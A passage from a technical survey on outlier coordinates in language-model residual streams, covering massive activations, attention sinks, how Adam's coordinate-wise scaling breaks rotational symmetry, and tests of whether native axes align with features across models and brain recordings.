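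These comparisons are uneven because an outlier coordinate accounts for far more of the vector's squared length than a random coordinate does. In the example with one entry of 20, zeroing that entry removes 24% of the squared length, while zeroing any other entry removes 0.06%. Both studies compared the outliers only with other coordinates, not with mixed directions along which the vector is similarly large.

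Even a perfectly controlled ablation would show only that a direction matters. In a rotated copy of the model, the same direction would be spread across all the coordinates, and removing it would do exactly the same damage. The kurtosis test and the large individual values provide the separate evidence that the direction lies along one coordinate in the original model.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

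The outliers that Dettmers and colleagues counted affect most tokens. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues described a rarer and more extreme kind, called massive activations, in which a few coordinates reach values in the hundreds or thousands on only a handful of tokens. These tokens are almost always the first token of the text or a delimiter such as a full stop. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models.

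One or two early MLP blocks write the huge values into the stream. Because blocks only add to the stream, the values stay there until one or a few blocks near the end add values of similar size and opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that massive activations appear abruptly within one layer.

The MLP blocks in these models project the stream twice and multiply the two results. If a vector extends ten times as far along a direction to which both projections respond strongly, the product is a hundred times as large. In Llama 2 7B, the coordinates with massive activations all respond to nearly the same trigger direction, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same fixed matrix to it in every text, which turns it towards the trigger direction. When Sun and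 colleagues put each vocabulary token in first position, over 98% of the tokens spiked in each of seven models.

Massive activations usually come with attention sinks. Many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, regardless of what it is. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so they must be assigned to some token even when none holds information useful to the head. After normalisation, the few huge values dominate the first token's vector, so it is almost the same in every text. Heads can learn to detect this vector and attend to it by default. Sun and colleagues compare massive activations to extra parameters stored in the stream, which would make them useful even though they carry no information about the text.

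Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, attribute an even larger role to a single coordinate. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the normalised input to the MLP block that creates the massive activations has a value of about 8.8 in coordinate 894 of the first token, and values below 2 in all the others. To test whether this large value alone is enough, they fed the block random vectors with a few large entries. The block produced massive activations when they swapped the largest entry into coordinate 894, but not when they swapped it into coordinate 0 or 1742. They found such a coordinate in each of six models, at a different position each time.

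Their explanation is a limit theorem. If one input coordinate has a very large value *x*, the block's output approaches *x*² times a fixed vector that depends only on the weights. For coordinate 894, the fixed vector comes almost entirely from one MLP neuron, number 1417, which writes large values to a few stream coordinates. Sun and colleagues had earlier assumed that the nonlinear function in the block hardly changes its input when a spike occurs, but Mao and colleagues found that this was roughly true of only one of the six models, Llama 2 7B.

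One experiment weakens the evidence that coordinate 894 controls the attention sink. Mao and colleagues overwrote the coordinate's value on the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured the share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share was 89% with the original value and stayed near 89% for every value down to −2.5. It fell to 46% only below about −7.5. Setting the coordinate to zero, the usual way to remove a coordinate's effect, therefore left the sink in place, so something else about the first token must be enough to maintain it. A large value in coordinate 894 can trigger massive activations, and a strongly negative one can prevent them, but the sink can persist without a large value.

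The random-vector experiment also compared coordinate 894 only with other single coordinates, so some combinations of coordinates might trigger the block more strongly. The theorem holds equally well for a large value along any such combined direction. Finding the trigger on one axis is therefore striking, but the mechanism does not require it to be there.

The same is true of the massive activations themselves. Suppose the first token has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate of a stream with 2,048. A rotation could spread this across all the coordinates, with a value of about 22 in each. Normalisation would still turn the result into a nearly constant vector, and heads could detect that vector just as easily. The benefit of a default explains why a model might build up a very large component along some direction, but not why that direction should be a coordinate axis.

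### Coordinate 275 and the word "the"

One outlier has an interpretable role as a gauge of the model's uncertainty. It is coordinate 275 in a model about the size of GPT-2, with 768 stream coordinates and 11 layers. If the final normalised vector points entirely in this coordinate's negative direction, the model predicts tokens roughly according to their overall frequency, regardless of the text. MLP neurons can make the coordinate more negative when the context is ambiguous and less negative when they detect something specific.

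The model needs something like this because its unembedding has no constant term for each token to record how common the token is. About half of the direction that best reproduces the overall frequencies lies along coordinate 275, and a quarter each along 360 and 573. Coordinate 360 favours words that begin a document, and 573 favours tokens in the middle of a word.

This role began in the first steps of training. The token for "the" makes up 3.4% of the training text, and its random starting embedding had an unusually low value, −3.7, in coordinate 275. The first training step lowered the coordinate's unembedding weights for tokens that often follow "the", which are mostly common tokens, and raised them for most others. On the second step, the MLP neurons learned to push towards common tokens, which made the coordinate more negative on 98% of inputs. From then on, almost every input had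 the same effect as "the", and the cycle repeated.

This history explains why the model developed a direction for uncertainty, but not why so much of that direction lies along one axis. The embedding of "the" had a value of 3.7 on coordinate 275, but its total length was about 28, as expected for 768 random entries of typical size one. A feedback loop that treated all directions alike would mostly have strengthened the embedding's own direction, which mixes all the coordinates. Similarly, a toy model with two coordinates spread what it learned over both when they started out alike, and used only the first when the first started with much larger values. In the larger model, something else probably favoured individual coordinates, and the optimiser is an obvious candidate. The evidence comes from 600 steps of training and does not include a test with the coordinate switched off.

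### Useful parts or by-products of training

The ablations show that trained models use their outliers, but Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) argue in *S²D* that outliers are artefacts of long training with AdamW, a common version of Adam. They compared CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, three image encoders with the same architecture and progressively more training, and found that the largest activations grew with each model. They traced these activations to a few directions that the weight matrices amplify much more than others. They then fine-tuned SigLIP2 with a penalty on that amplification. The largest activation fell from 176 to 60 in one layer and from 1,166 to 615 in another. Accuracy stayed at 85.0%, and after rounding to 4 bits it was 73.0% instead of 65.6%.

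So at least some of the outliers' size is unnecessary, but the study is only indirect evidence about the residual stream. Chavan and colleagues measured MLP neurons in image models, and the nonlinear function already gives those neurons a privileged basis. The three encoders differ in more than the length of their training, and none was pre-trained with another optimiser. Chavan and colleagues also write that outliers in language models can be 150,000 times larger than typical activations. They apparently mistook the number of outliers that Dettmers and colleagues counted for the outliers' size.

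In a closer test, Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The table gives each version's perplexity and largest activation, along with a measure of how common attention sinks are.

| Version | Perplexity | Attention sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
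| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function on each coordinate instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention with an input-dependent gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

The second and third versions have many attention sinks but much smaller activations, so a model can form sinks without extreme values. In the fourth, the gate lets a head reduce its own output directly, and both the sinks and the massive activations nearly disappear. None of these three versions predicts text worse than the standard model. Massive activations therefore look like one solution to a problem that other designs solve differently. Their size also depends on training choices that have little to do with this problem, as the model without weight decay shows.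 Doubling the training text halved the largest activation, so longer training does not always make outliers grow, although it seemed to in the image encoders.

The third version also shows that a privileged basis need not produce large values. Its bounded function acts on each coordinate separately, so this version distinguishes the native axes more sharply than the standard one does, but its largest activation is only 4% of the standard architecture's.

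A model can thus use an outlier without needing it to be that large or to lie on that particular coordinate. The model that Elhage and colleagues trained with independent rotations shows that the particular coordinate is unnecessary, but it may still have had very large values along directions that mix several coordinates, which the kurtosis test would have missed.

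## How the Adam optimiser treats coordinates that the loss cannot tell apart

Training selects weights through the optimiser as well as the loss, because the optimiser turns the loss's gradient into a change in the weights. The symmetry argument omits this step, since its first premise is that training selects weights only through the loss. An optimiser that handles each weight separately, as Adam does, can distinguish the native axes from other directions even if the loss does not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out the other causes of outliers they tested, which left Adam as the remaining suspected cause.

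### From a gradient to a step

Let *w* be the list of all the weights and *g* the gradient, which has one slope of the loss for each weight. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient:

*w* ← *w* − *ηg*.

The number *η* is the learning rate. In practice *g* comes from a random batch of text, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD with momentum replaces *g* with a running average of recent gradients.

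Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

*m* ← *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

*v* ← *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − *η* *m*/(√*v* + *ε*).

*β*₁ and *β*₂, often 0.9 and 0.999, determine how slowly old gradients fade from the averages, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam does the squaring, the square root and the division separately for each weight, so a weight whose gradients are typically a hundredth the size of another's moves about as far as the other. On the first step, a correction for starting both averages at zero makes *m* equal to *g* and *v* equal to *g*², so every weight moves up or down by the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient.

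*Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) reports that AdamW, the version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, is still the standard for judging new optimisers.

### Rotating, stepping and rotating back

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) proves that SGD is rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating the starting weights rotates the whole training run and changes nothing else. If a rotation *Q* turns the weights *w* into *Qw*, it turns the gradient *g* into *Qg*. With learning rate *η*, the next step gives *Qw* − *ηQg* = *Q*(*w* − *ηg*), which is a rotated copy of the weights that SGD would otherwise have reached. The same holds for every later step. It also holds with momentum, because an average of rotated gradients is the rotated average.

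Adam's update depends on the choice of basis from the first step. Suppose an MLP neuron writes to a stream with two coordinates, and the gradient for its two writing weights is (3, 1). The table compares a step taken in the original basis with one taken after a 45-degree rotation and then rotated back. Both steps are shown without the learning rate and the minus sign.

| | Gradient descent | Adam |
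|---|---|---|
| Step without rotation | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient after rotation | (1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Step in the rotated basis | (1.41, 2.83) | (1, 1) |
| The same step, rotated back | (3, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

Gradient descent takes the same step in both bases. Adam changes both weights equally in one basis and only the first weight in the other. Both Adam steps lower the loss by similar amounts (in the ratio 4 to 4.24), so the difference between them comes from the basis in which the computer stores the weights, not from the loss.

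*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes what happens when a transformer and a copy with a rotated residual stream are trained on the same texts in the same order. SGD keeps their outputs identical at every step, but Adam does not. The SGD result is exact only if the normalisation has no separate gain for each coordinate, because rotating a model with separate gains does not produce a model of the same design.

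The first step of the symmetry argument is therefore false for models trained with Adam. Two sets of starting weights that compute the same function can lead to different trained models.

### Reordering and sign changes

Adam takes the same step after some changes of basis. For example, swapping the two coordinates and flipping one sign turns the gradient (3, 1) into (−1, 3). Adam's step is then (−1, 1), and undoing the swap and the flip gives (1, 1), the same as before. This happens because Adam squares each entry of the gradient separately, so signs and order don't matter. The change in this example is a rotation by 90 degrees, so a large rotation can leave Adam's run unaffected when a smaller one alters it.

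Adam therefore treats the set of native axes differently from other sets of axes, but it treats all the axes within that set alike. If the random starting weights follow the same distribution for every coordinate, and that distribution is symmetric around zero, any two coordinates, such as 17 and 904, are equally likely to become outliers, and either sign is equally likely. This fits the two copies of BERT-base whose outliers lie in different coordinates and have opposite signs. Because of this symmetry, anyone comparing the coordinates of two models has to match them up first and allow for sign changes.

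### Nine optimisers and four kinds of twin

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives a general test for equivariance. It concerns models that use two matrices only through their product, where rotating both matrices together changes nothing. Let *G* be the gradient for one of them. A rule that uses only the current gradient is equivariant exactly when its step has the form

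*H*(*GG*ᵀ)*G*,

where *H* is a matrix that depends only on *GG*ᵀ, the table of dot products between the rows of *G*. Rotation leaves these dot products unchanged. For the single row (3, 1), *GG*ᵀ is just the number 10, so an equivariant rule can only multiply (3, 1) by some number. Adam's step (1, 1) is not a multiple of (3, 1), so Adam fails the test.

Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, takes steps that rotate with the coordinates. Any matrix *G* can be written as *LSR*ᵀ, where *L* and *R* contain perpendicular directions and *S* contains the amounts by which *G* stretches vectors along them. Muon does this for a running average of the gradients, sets all the nonzero amounts to one, and uses *LR*ᵀ as its step. If a rotation turns *G* into *GQ*, the step becomes *LR*ᵀ*Q*, which is the old step rotated in the same way. Like Adam, Muon evens out the large and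 small parts of a gradient, but along directions that come from the gradient rather than along the coordinate axes.

Singh tested nine optimisers on reconstructing a 40-by-40 matrix of rank three from a limited set of measurements. Many matrices fit the measurements perfectly, so the result depends on the optimiser. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one denominator shared by all weights are equivariant. Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor are not. At each optimiser's best learning rate, the worst run in the equivariant group had a relative error of 0.313, and the best run in the other group had 0.337. Ordinary Adam's relative error averaged 0.570, compared with 0.201 for the shared-denominator version.

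On larger matrices, equivariant optimisers did not always do better. Shampoo usually did worse than Adam despite being equivariant, a property that guarantees only that the result does not depend on the basis. Signum, which is not equivariant, recovered the matrix almost perfectly if its learning rate fell slowly enough. Singh also tested an equivariant version of Adam that still gives different rows different step sizes. Its error was 0.461, which closes only about 30% of the gap between Adam and the shared-denominator version.

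An attention head has the same symmetry, because its query and key matrices affect its output only through their product. Singh trained pairs of two-layer transformers, or twins, to add numbers modulo 47. The twins in each pair received the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

| Twin | Difference in starting weights | What the pair measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge | A random rotation of each head's queries and keys together | Whether the optimiser respects the symmetry |
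| Identity | None | Whether the code works |
| Noise | A perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ | How far tiny errors grow by themselves |
| Different-init | Unrelated random weights | How far apart separate runs end up |

After one step of Adam, the gauge twins' outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as the noise twins' outputs. By the end of training, the gauge twins' query-key products differed by 56% of their size. Rotating the heads does not change these products, so the twins had learned to attend differently. Under SGD and shared-denominator Adam, the gauge twins stayed as close together as the noise twins. Under Muon, the gauge twins drifted apart later in training, but so did the noise twins, which suggests numerical error.

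The split can have practical effects. Averaging the weights of two gauge twins trained with Adam on text raised the loss by 0.052, even after aligning them with the best rotation. Averaging did not raise the loss for twins trained with the equivariant methods.

The symmetry in all these experiments lies inside attention heads and factored matrices, not in the residual stream. The same algebra applies to the stream, because rotating it multiplies each writing matrix and its gradient by *Q*, so Adam's squaring breaks the symmetry on the first step there too. However, the measurements can't be applied to the stream. Each head can have its own rotation of 16 or 64 dimensions, whereas all blocks must share one rotation of the whole stream, and a split in query-key products doesn't show whether any stream coordinate becomes large.

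### Whether the native axes help Adam

*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* argues that the difference between a model and its rotated copy is a kind of noise in training, and that removing it might improve performance. Maes and colleagues tested how much the basis matters by leaving the model in its usual form, rotating each gradient, computing Adam's step from the result, and rotating the step back. A random rotation across all the weights at once slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% for a small image transformer. After such a rotation, typical gradient sizes vary less from weight to weight, so Adam has less to adapt to.

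This does not show that the stream's axes are useful. A global rotation mixes weights that have little in common, such as those of the embedding and an attention head in the last layer. When Maes and colleagues mixed only the weights leading into the same output neuron, neither transformer trained noticeably worse, and GPT-2 did slightly better. In a matrix that reads from the stream, each of those weights corresponds to a different stream coordinate. So, at least for these matrices, Adam seems to learn just as fast with random mixtures of the coordinates as with the coordinates themselves. It learned faster than in the native basis when the researchers used perpendicular directions computed from the gradient and updated every 200 steps.

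With Adam, the choice of axes can also change the function a model learns, not just how the model stores it. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained small ReLU networks to separate two classes of points in a plane, where the best boundary was bent. Adam learned a bent boundary, while gradient descent learned a straight one. When the researchers rotated all the points by less than six degrees, Adam also learned a straight boundary, which was worse than the one gradient descent found. They proved a version of this result for sign descent, which is Adam using only the current gradient. The task is artificial, and the researchers chose its axes, which are those of the input rather than of a residual stream.

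### Training with the same scaling along different axes

The most direct way to test whether Adam causes outliers is to train the same architecture with Adam and with SGD. A 12-million-parameter transformer trained with Adam on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, ended up with an excess kurtosis above 100. With SGD and momentum, the excess kurtosis stayed at about 0 throughout training. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

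The losses match, so poor training does not explain the absence of outliers, and SGD's longer run gave them more time to appear. But the model is about a seventeenth the size of the one Elhage and colleagues studied, and its training text is much simpler than a normal training set. The result also does not show which aspect of Adam matters, since SGD has no per-weight scaling at all.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) kept Adam's scaling but applied it along different axes. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, multiplies the gradient of each weight matrix by a separate fixed random rotation, applies Adam to the result, and rotates the step back. They tested it on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters, together with two changes to the architecture. One replaced the separate normalisation gains with a single gain for all coordinates. The other added one to the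 denominator of the attention softmax, so that a head's weights could sum to less than one and the head no longer had to place unused attention on the first token.

| Optimiser | Softmax in attention | Normalisation gains | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Modified | One per coordinate | 26.6 | 230 |
| Adam | Modified | Shared | 26.6 | 140 |
| RMSProp | Modified | Shared | 27.4 | 70.5 |
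| SGD with momentum, eight times longer | Modified | Shared | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | Shared | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | One per coordinate | 26.7 | 381 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary | Shared | 27.3 | 323 |

The second and fifth rows provide the best evidence that Adam causes the high kurtosis. The two models have the same architecture, training time and form of scaling, and they predict text about equally well. Changing the axes along which Adam scales the gradient lowered the kurtosis from 140 to 3.0, the value for a Gaussian. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together lowered it from 352 to 3.0 on tokens after the first, without raising perplexity.

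### Separating the optimiser from the architecture

Adam's axes are not the only cause of the outliers. In the sixth row of the table, OrthoAdam with a separate gain for each coordinate produced larger outliers than ordinary Adam. Either Adam or the separate gains seem to be enough to produce outliers, which helps to explain why Elhage and colleagues still found them after removing the separate gains but keeping Adam. In these models, the outliers disappeared only when neither the optimiser nor the normalisation distinguished the native axes.

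The last row is harder to explain. The softmax never receives the stream's coordinates, so restoring the ordinary softmax should not bring back large values along the axes. In longer runs, Kaul and colleagues found that OrthoAdam with the ordinary softmax reduced kurtosis from 142 to 20 on later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 on the first, so the huge values there evidently have a different cause from the outliers on other tokens. The rotation may also have been incomplete. Rotating all the entries of a 768-by-768 weight matrix together would require a matrix of about 350 billion numbers, so any practical version has to mix fewer weights at a time, which may leave some trace of the native axes.

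Experiments with Muon gave similar results at larger scale. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

| Training | Perplexity | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.4 | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 11.4 | 1,575 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 11.7 | 361 |
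| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and two architecture changes | 11.2 | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam everywhere except in the embeddings made little difference to the kurtosis. Replacing it there as well removed most of the kurtosis, but much remained. The two architecture changes were a single normalisation gain and an extra trained matrix between the embeddings and the stream. With the extra matrix, the axes along which Adam scales the embeddings need not be the stream's axes. Either change alone left an excess kurtosis of at least 67. With both, no outliers appeared even after a trillion tokens, although heads still used attention sinks.

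Park and colleagues did not train a model with both changes and Adam throughout, so their results do not show how much of the final drop is due to Muon. The second row matters in practice because, as Xu notes, people who train with Muon usually use AdamW for embeddings and gains. A model "trained with Muon" may therefore have coordinates as unusual as any other model's.

Changing the architecture can also suppress outliers, even when the model is still trained with Adam. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) removed the normalisation layers, scaled down what each block adds to the stream, and normalised queries and keys to keep attention stable. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained with AdamW, kurtosis stayed at around 20 or less, while its peak in the standard design was sometimes over 100 times higher. Both designs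 reached a perplexity of 13.9. Removing only the normalisation layers' gains did not help. So Adam's dependence on the axes does not always produce large outliers, and normalisation contributes to them through something besides its gains.

*Beyond Outliers* compares more optimisers, and its results do not follow the division between equivariant and coordinate-wise ones. Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with up to six optimisers and measured the ratio of the largest to the median value in the input to the final layer. Muon had the lowest ratio, but Shampoo had the highest, even though it passes Singh's test. Raising the learning rate raised the ratio under every optimiser. Their architecture uses RMSNorm, which normally has a gain for each coordinate, so an equivariant optimiser would not make the whole training process equivariant.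 This could explain why the results do not follow the division, but the study does not separate this explanation from others.

The ratio is also a poor guide to how much damage rounding does. Vlassis and colleagues trained 760-million-parameter models to the same loss, then rounded their weights and activations to four bits. After rounding, the model trained with Shampoo averaged 59.3% on three tests, and the one trained with Muon averaged 50.0%. Large coordinates make rounding harder within a layer, but the total damage also depends on how errors grow from one layer to the next.

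### From unequal steps to large coordinates

Outliers must come from something later in training than Adam's first step, because that step spreads changes over the coordinates more evenly than chance would. For a neuron that writes to 1,280 coordinates, the first step changes every writing weight by the same amount, up or down. If the signs are balanced, the vector of changes has a kurtosis of about 1, compared with 3 for a random direction.

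One possible explanation is the way Adam handles noise. Once its averages have settled, Adam moves each weight in proportion to the weight's average gradient divided by the root mean square of its gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights alternates between (1, 3) and (1, −1). Both weights have an average gradient of 1, so gradient descent moves them equally. The root mean squares are 1 and 2.24, so Adam moves them in the proportion 1 to 0.45, with the steadier gradient producing the larger move. If someone rotates the gradients by 45 degrees, applies Adam and rotates the update back, the two weights move equally again. Noise can therefore tilt an update towards a single coordinate when Adam is applied along the native axes.

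The tilt would have to reinforce itself to produce an outlier. The gradient for a reading weight is the coordinate's value multiplied by a slope of the loss, so if the slope is steady, a coordinate that is always positive gives a steadier gradient than one that keeps changing sign. Almost all of the outlier coordinates that Dettmers and colleagues found keep one sign. A coordinate that happened to start out nearly constant might therefore receive larger changes, come to dominate the stream, and then receive more. This is a guess about the dynamics, but it fits Kaul and colleagues' observation that the largest weights in their models were attached to outlier coordinates, since Adam must have moved those weights further than others over the whole of training.

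Other evidence suggests that the scaling contributes to outliers. He and colleagues identify large learning rates combined with per-weight scaling as important for outliers, and Chavan and colleagues cite them for the result that weaker scaling means fewer outliers. Raising *ε* weakens the scaling. When *ε* is much larger than √*v*, Adam divides every weight's average gradient by almost the same number, so it behaves like SGD with momentum.

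The architecture's role is clearer from an identity that He and colleagues use. Let *X* be a table with *n* tokens as rows and *d* coordinates as columns, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. They measure kurtosis on the typical size of each coordinate across tokens, which gives 1 if all coordinates are equally large and *d* if one coordinate holds everything. Then

*n*²*d* × kurtosis + *C* = *T*,

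where *C* is the sum of the squared dot products between different columns, and *T* is the sum of the squared dot products between all pairs of rows, including each row with itself. *T* depends only on how long and how similar the tokens' vectors are, so rotating the stream leaves it unchanged.

Suppose there are two tokens and two coordinates, and both tokens have the vector (1.41, 0). Then *T* is 16, the kurtosis is 2 and *C* is 0. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into (1, 1). *T* is still 16, but the kurtosis falls to 1 and *C* rises to 8. If the tokens instead had perpendicular vectors of the same length, *T* would be 8, and the kurtosis could not exceed 1 in any basis.

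Outliers of this kind therefore occur only when tokens have similar vectors, and the architecture and the data can produce that similarity without favouring any axis. The basis determines how much of the similarity appears as a few large coordinates and how much as correlations between coordinates of ordinary size. Adam and the gains can affect this split, but the loss alone cannot.

### Whether the optimiser gives a coordinate content

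The experiments with different optimisers measure how large coordinates are, but not what information they carry. A coordinate can be large on every token and still vary in a useful way, as coordinate 275 does with the model's uncertainty. Outlier coordinates might therefore carry meaning, although Kaul and colleagues suspect that they correspond to no meaningful feature of the text, because the same ones are large whatever the input.

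Because Adam's updates depend on the axes, we no longer have reason to expect an ordinary coordinate to match features only as well as a random direction does, but we have no clear reason to expect it to do better either. Adam's even first step pushes a feature away from the axes, while its tilt towards steadier gradients pulls the feature closer. In the example with two weights, a direction that would have had 0.71 of its length along each coordinate ends up with 0.91 along one of them. In a stream with thousands of coordinates, such tilts might make many coordinates align slightly with some feature without giving any coordinate a feature of its own.

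Training the same architecture with SGD and one gain shared across all coordinates would help to show whether Adam or the per-coordinate gains cause any advantage the native axes have over rotated ones. Whatever part of that advantage they cause should then disappear.

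## Whether coordinates recur across models and match linguistic features

The optimiser can favour the native axes, but we need measurements to tell whether those axes match linguistic features or recur in other models. De Varda and colleagues compared the native axes with randomly rotated ones in 12 language models and found that the native axes had a small advantage almost everywhere. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, seems to contradict this finding. It concludes that the residual streams of separately trained models differ by a uniformly random rotation, which would give the native axes no advantage.

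### Scoring one axis at a time

De Varda and colleagues compare a model's coordinates with a set of targets, which can be another model's coordinates, recordings from small regions of the brain, or linguistic features. They match each target with one of the model's coordinates.

1. On a training set of texts, they find the coordinate whose values correlate most strongly with the target, whether positively or negatively.
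2. On held-out texts, they measure the correlation between the two again, reversing its sign if the training correlation was negative.
3. They average the results over all targets.

Suppose coordinate 17 has the strongest correlation with some target on the training texts, at −0.42. If its correlation on the held-out texts is −0.30, the target contributes 0.30 to the average. If it is +0.05, the target contributes −0.05.

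The held-out texts are necessary because a coordinate can be selected in the first step by chance. With 376 training sentences, as in the comparison between models, the best of 768 unrelated coordinates would typically reach a correlation of about 0.17. Several targets may be matched to the same coordinate, so a high score does not require a one-to-one correspondence between two models.

The researchers then rotate the activations at random and score the rotated axes in the same way. They also try partial rotations. A rotation in a high-dimensional space turns many separate planes, each by its own angle, and a partial rotation turns every plane by the same fraction of its angle. If the native axes were arbitrary, the score would stay the same as the fraction rose from zero to one.

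A third score estimates the maximum that any rotation could reach. An optimiser starts from the native axes and adjusts the rotation to raise the score on the training texts, and the researchers keep the rotation that scores highest on a separate validation set. The search may miss the best rotation, so the true maximum could be higher.

### Agreement with other models and with the brain

The 12 models come from six families and have between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Three are Mamba models, which carry information along the text without attention. To compare models, the researchers paired Pythia-160M with each of the others and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. They ran the models on 627 sentences and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each sentence.

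| Target | Native axes | Random rotation | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of another model | 0.27 | 0.25 | 8% |
| Brain responses to 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 | 17% |
| Brain responses to 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 | 27% |

The native axes scored higher than the rotated axes in all 12 pairs of models, and the score fell almost steadily as the rotation increased. The two Pythia-160M models matched each other better than any other pair, with a score of 0.30, but their score fell by about as much as the others did. A shared design and size therefore raise the overall agreement without increasing the native axes' advantage.

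Most of the agreement between models does not depend on the native axes, since a random rotation only lowers the correlation from 0.27 to 0.25. A native axis accounts for about 7% of its partner's variance, and a randomly rotated one for about 6%. One would expect this if the two streams vary mainly along a few shared directions, such as the topic of the sentence. Nearly every coordinate, and nearly every random mixture of coordinates, would then partly reflect those directions.

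The brain data come from nine people who read the same sentences in a scanner that measures blood oxygen. De Varda and colleagues used voxels (small blocks of tissue) in areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of invented words. They kept the 20% of these voxels with the most repeatable responses. Even so, two recordings of the same voxel had an average correlation of only 0.089 for one set of sentences and 0.131 for the other, which helps explain why all the scores are low. The native axes did better in all 12 models on both sets.

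A match with the brain may involve only a small part of the stream. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Finn, 2026) reports that 1–3% of a model's dimensions, or about 8 to 23 in a stream with 768 coordinates, predict brain responses as well as the full representation does. These dimensions are not the directions along which the stream varies most. The brain scores therefore show how the native axes relate to a small subspace, but not how they relate to everything else the model represents.

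### Agreement with linguistic features

De Varda and colleagues used five sets of features to test whether coordinates carry meaning as well as whether they recur across models. Three sets contain pairs of one correct and one incorrect item. The Wug test adds endings to invented words, BLiMP contrasts grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the hypernymy set contrasts phrases such as "caterpillars, and other insects" and "caterpillars, and other gems". The other two sets contain people's ratings of 13,372 words, one on six kinds of perception and the other on three emotional qualities, such as pleasantness.

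| Feature set | Native score minus random score | Models in which native axes did better | Score after the best rotation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wug | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| BLiMP | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Hypernymy | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Perceptual ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The average advantage was positive for all 12 kinds of grammatical contrast sampled from BLiMP and statistically significant for eight. It tended to be larger for contrasts in word form, such as irregular participles, than for purely structural ones. These tests measure whether a coordinate separates correct examples from incorrect ones, which is a narrower question than whether it represents a feature such as the plural.

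The best rotation scored higher than the native axes in every model and on every target. For a single feature, however, this comparison is very demanding, because the rotation only has to align one axis with the direction that best predicts the feature. It therefore scores close to a linear probe, which can combine every coordinate. The native axes would score lower unless one coordinate were dedicated to the feature.

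The researchers worried that the ceiling was unfair because each feature set had its own rotation, whereas there is only one native basis. When they fitted one rotation to all 16 tasks together, counting each BLiMP contrast as a task, the scores changed by at most 0.015. This answers the objection for these features. However, the tasks contain only 23 separate targets, and even the smallest streams have 768 dimensions, so a rotation can give each target its own axis. It could not do this for all of a model's features if they were in superposition.

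The gap is smaller for the brain. With all the language voxels included, the scores on the 384 sentences were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation found. On the 243 sentences they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both sets, the native axes' gain over random axes was about a third of the rotation's gain. Because the recordings are few and noisy, the best possible rotation may score much higher than the one the search found.

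### Sparse readouts and growth during training

De Varda and colleagues also fitted linear readouts that predict a feature from all the coordinates at once. They computed the kurtosis of each readout's weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger in magnitude than the rest. In every model, the median kurtosis was higher in the native basis than after random rotations.

They suggest that concentrating a feature in a few coordinates could reduce interference between features, but that the stream has to hold too many features to separate them completely. They did not test whether interference falls. They also fitted the readouts themselves, using regressions, so the readouts don't show that the model's own blocks read from only a few coordinates.

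The advantage of the native axes develops during training. The researchers compared two differently seeded Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 29 points in training. Before training, the native score exceeded the random one by an average of 0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the end, the difference averaged 0.014 and was between 0.009 and 0.017 at every size. Most of the growth came after 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and the difference was still rising when training stopped.

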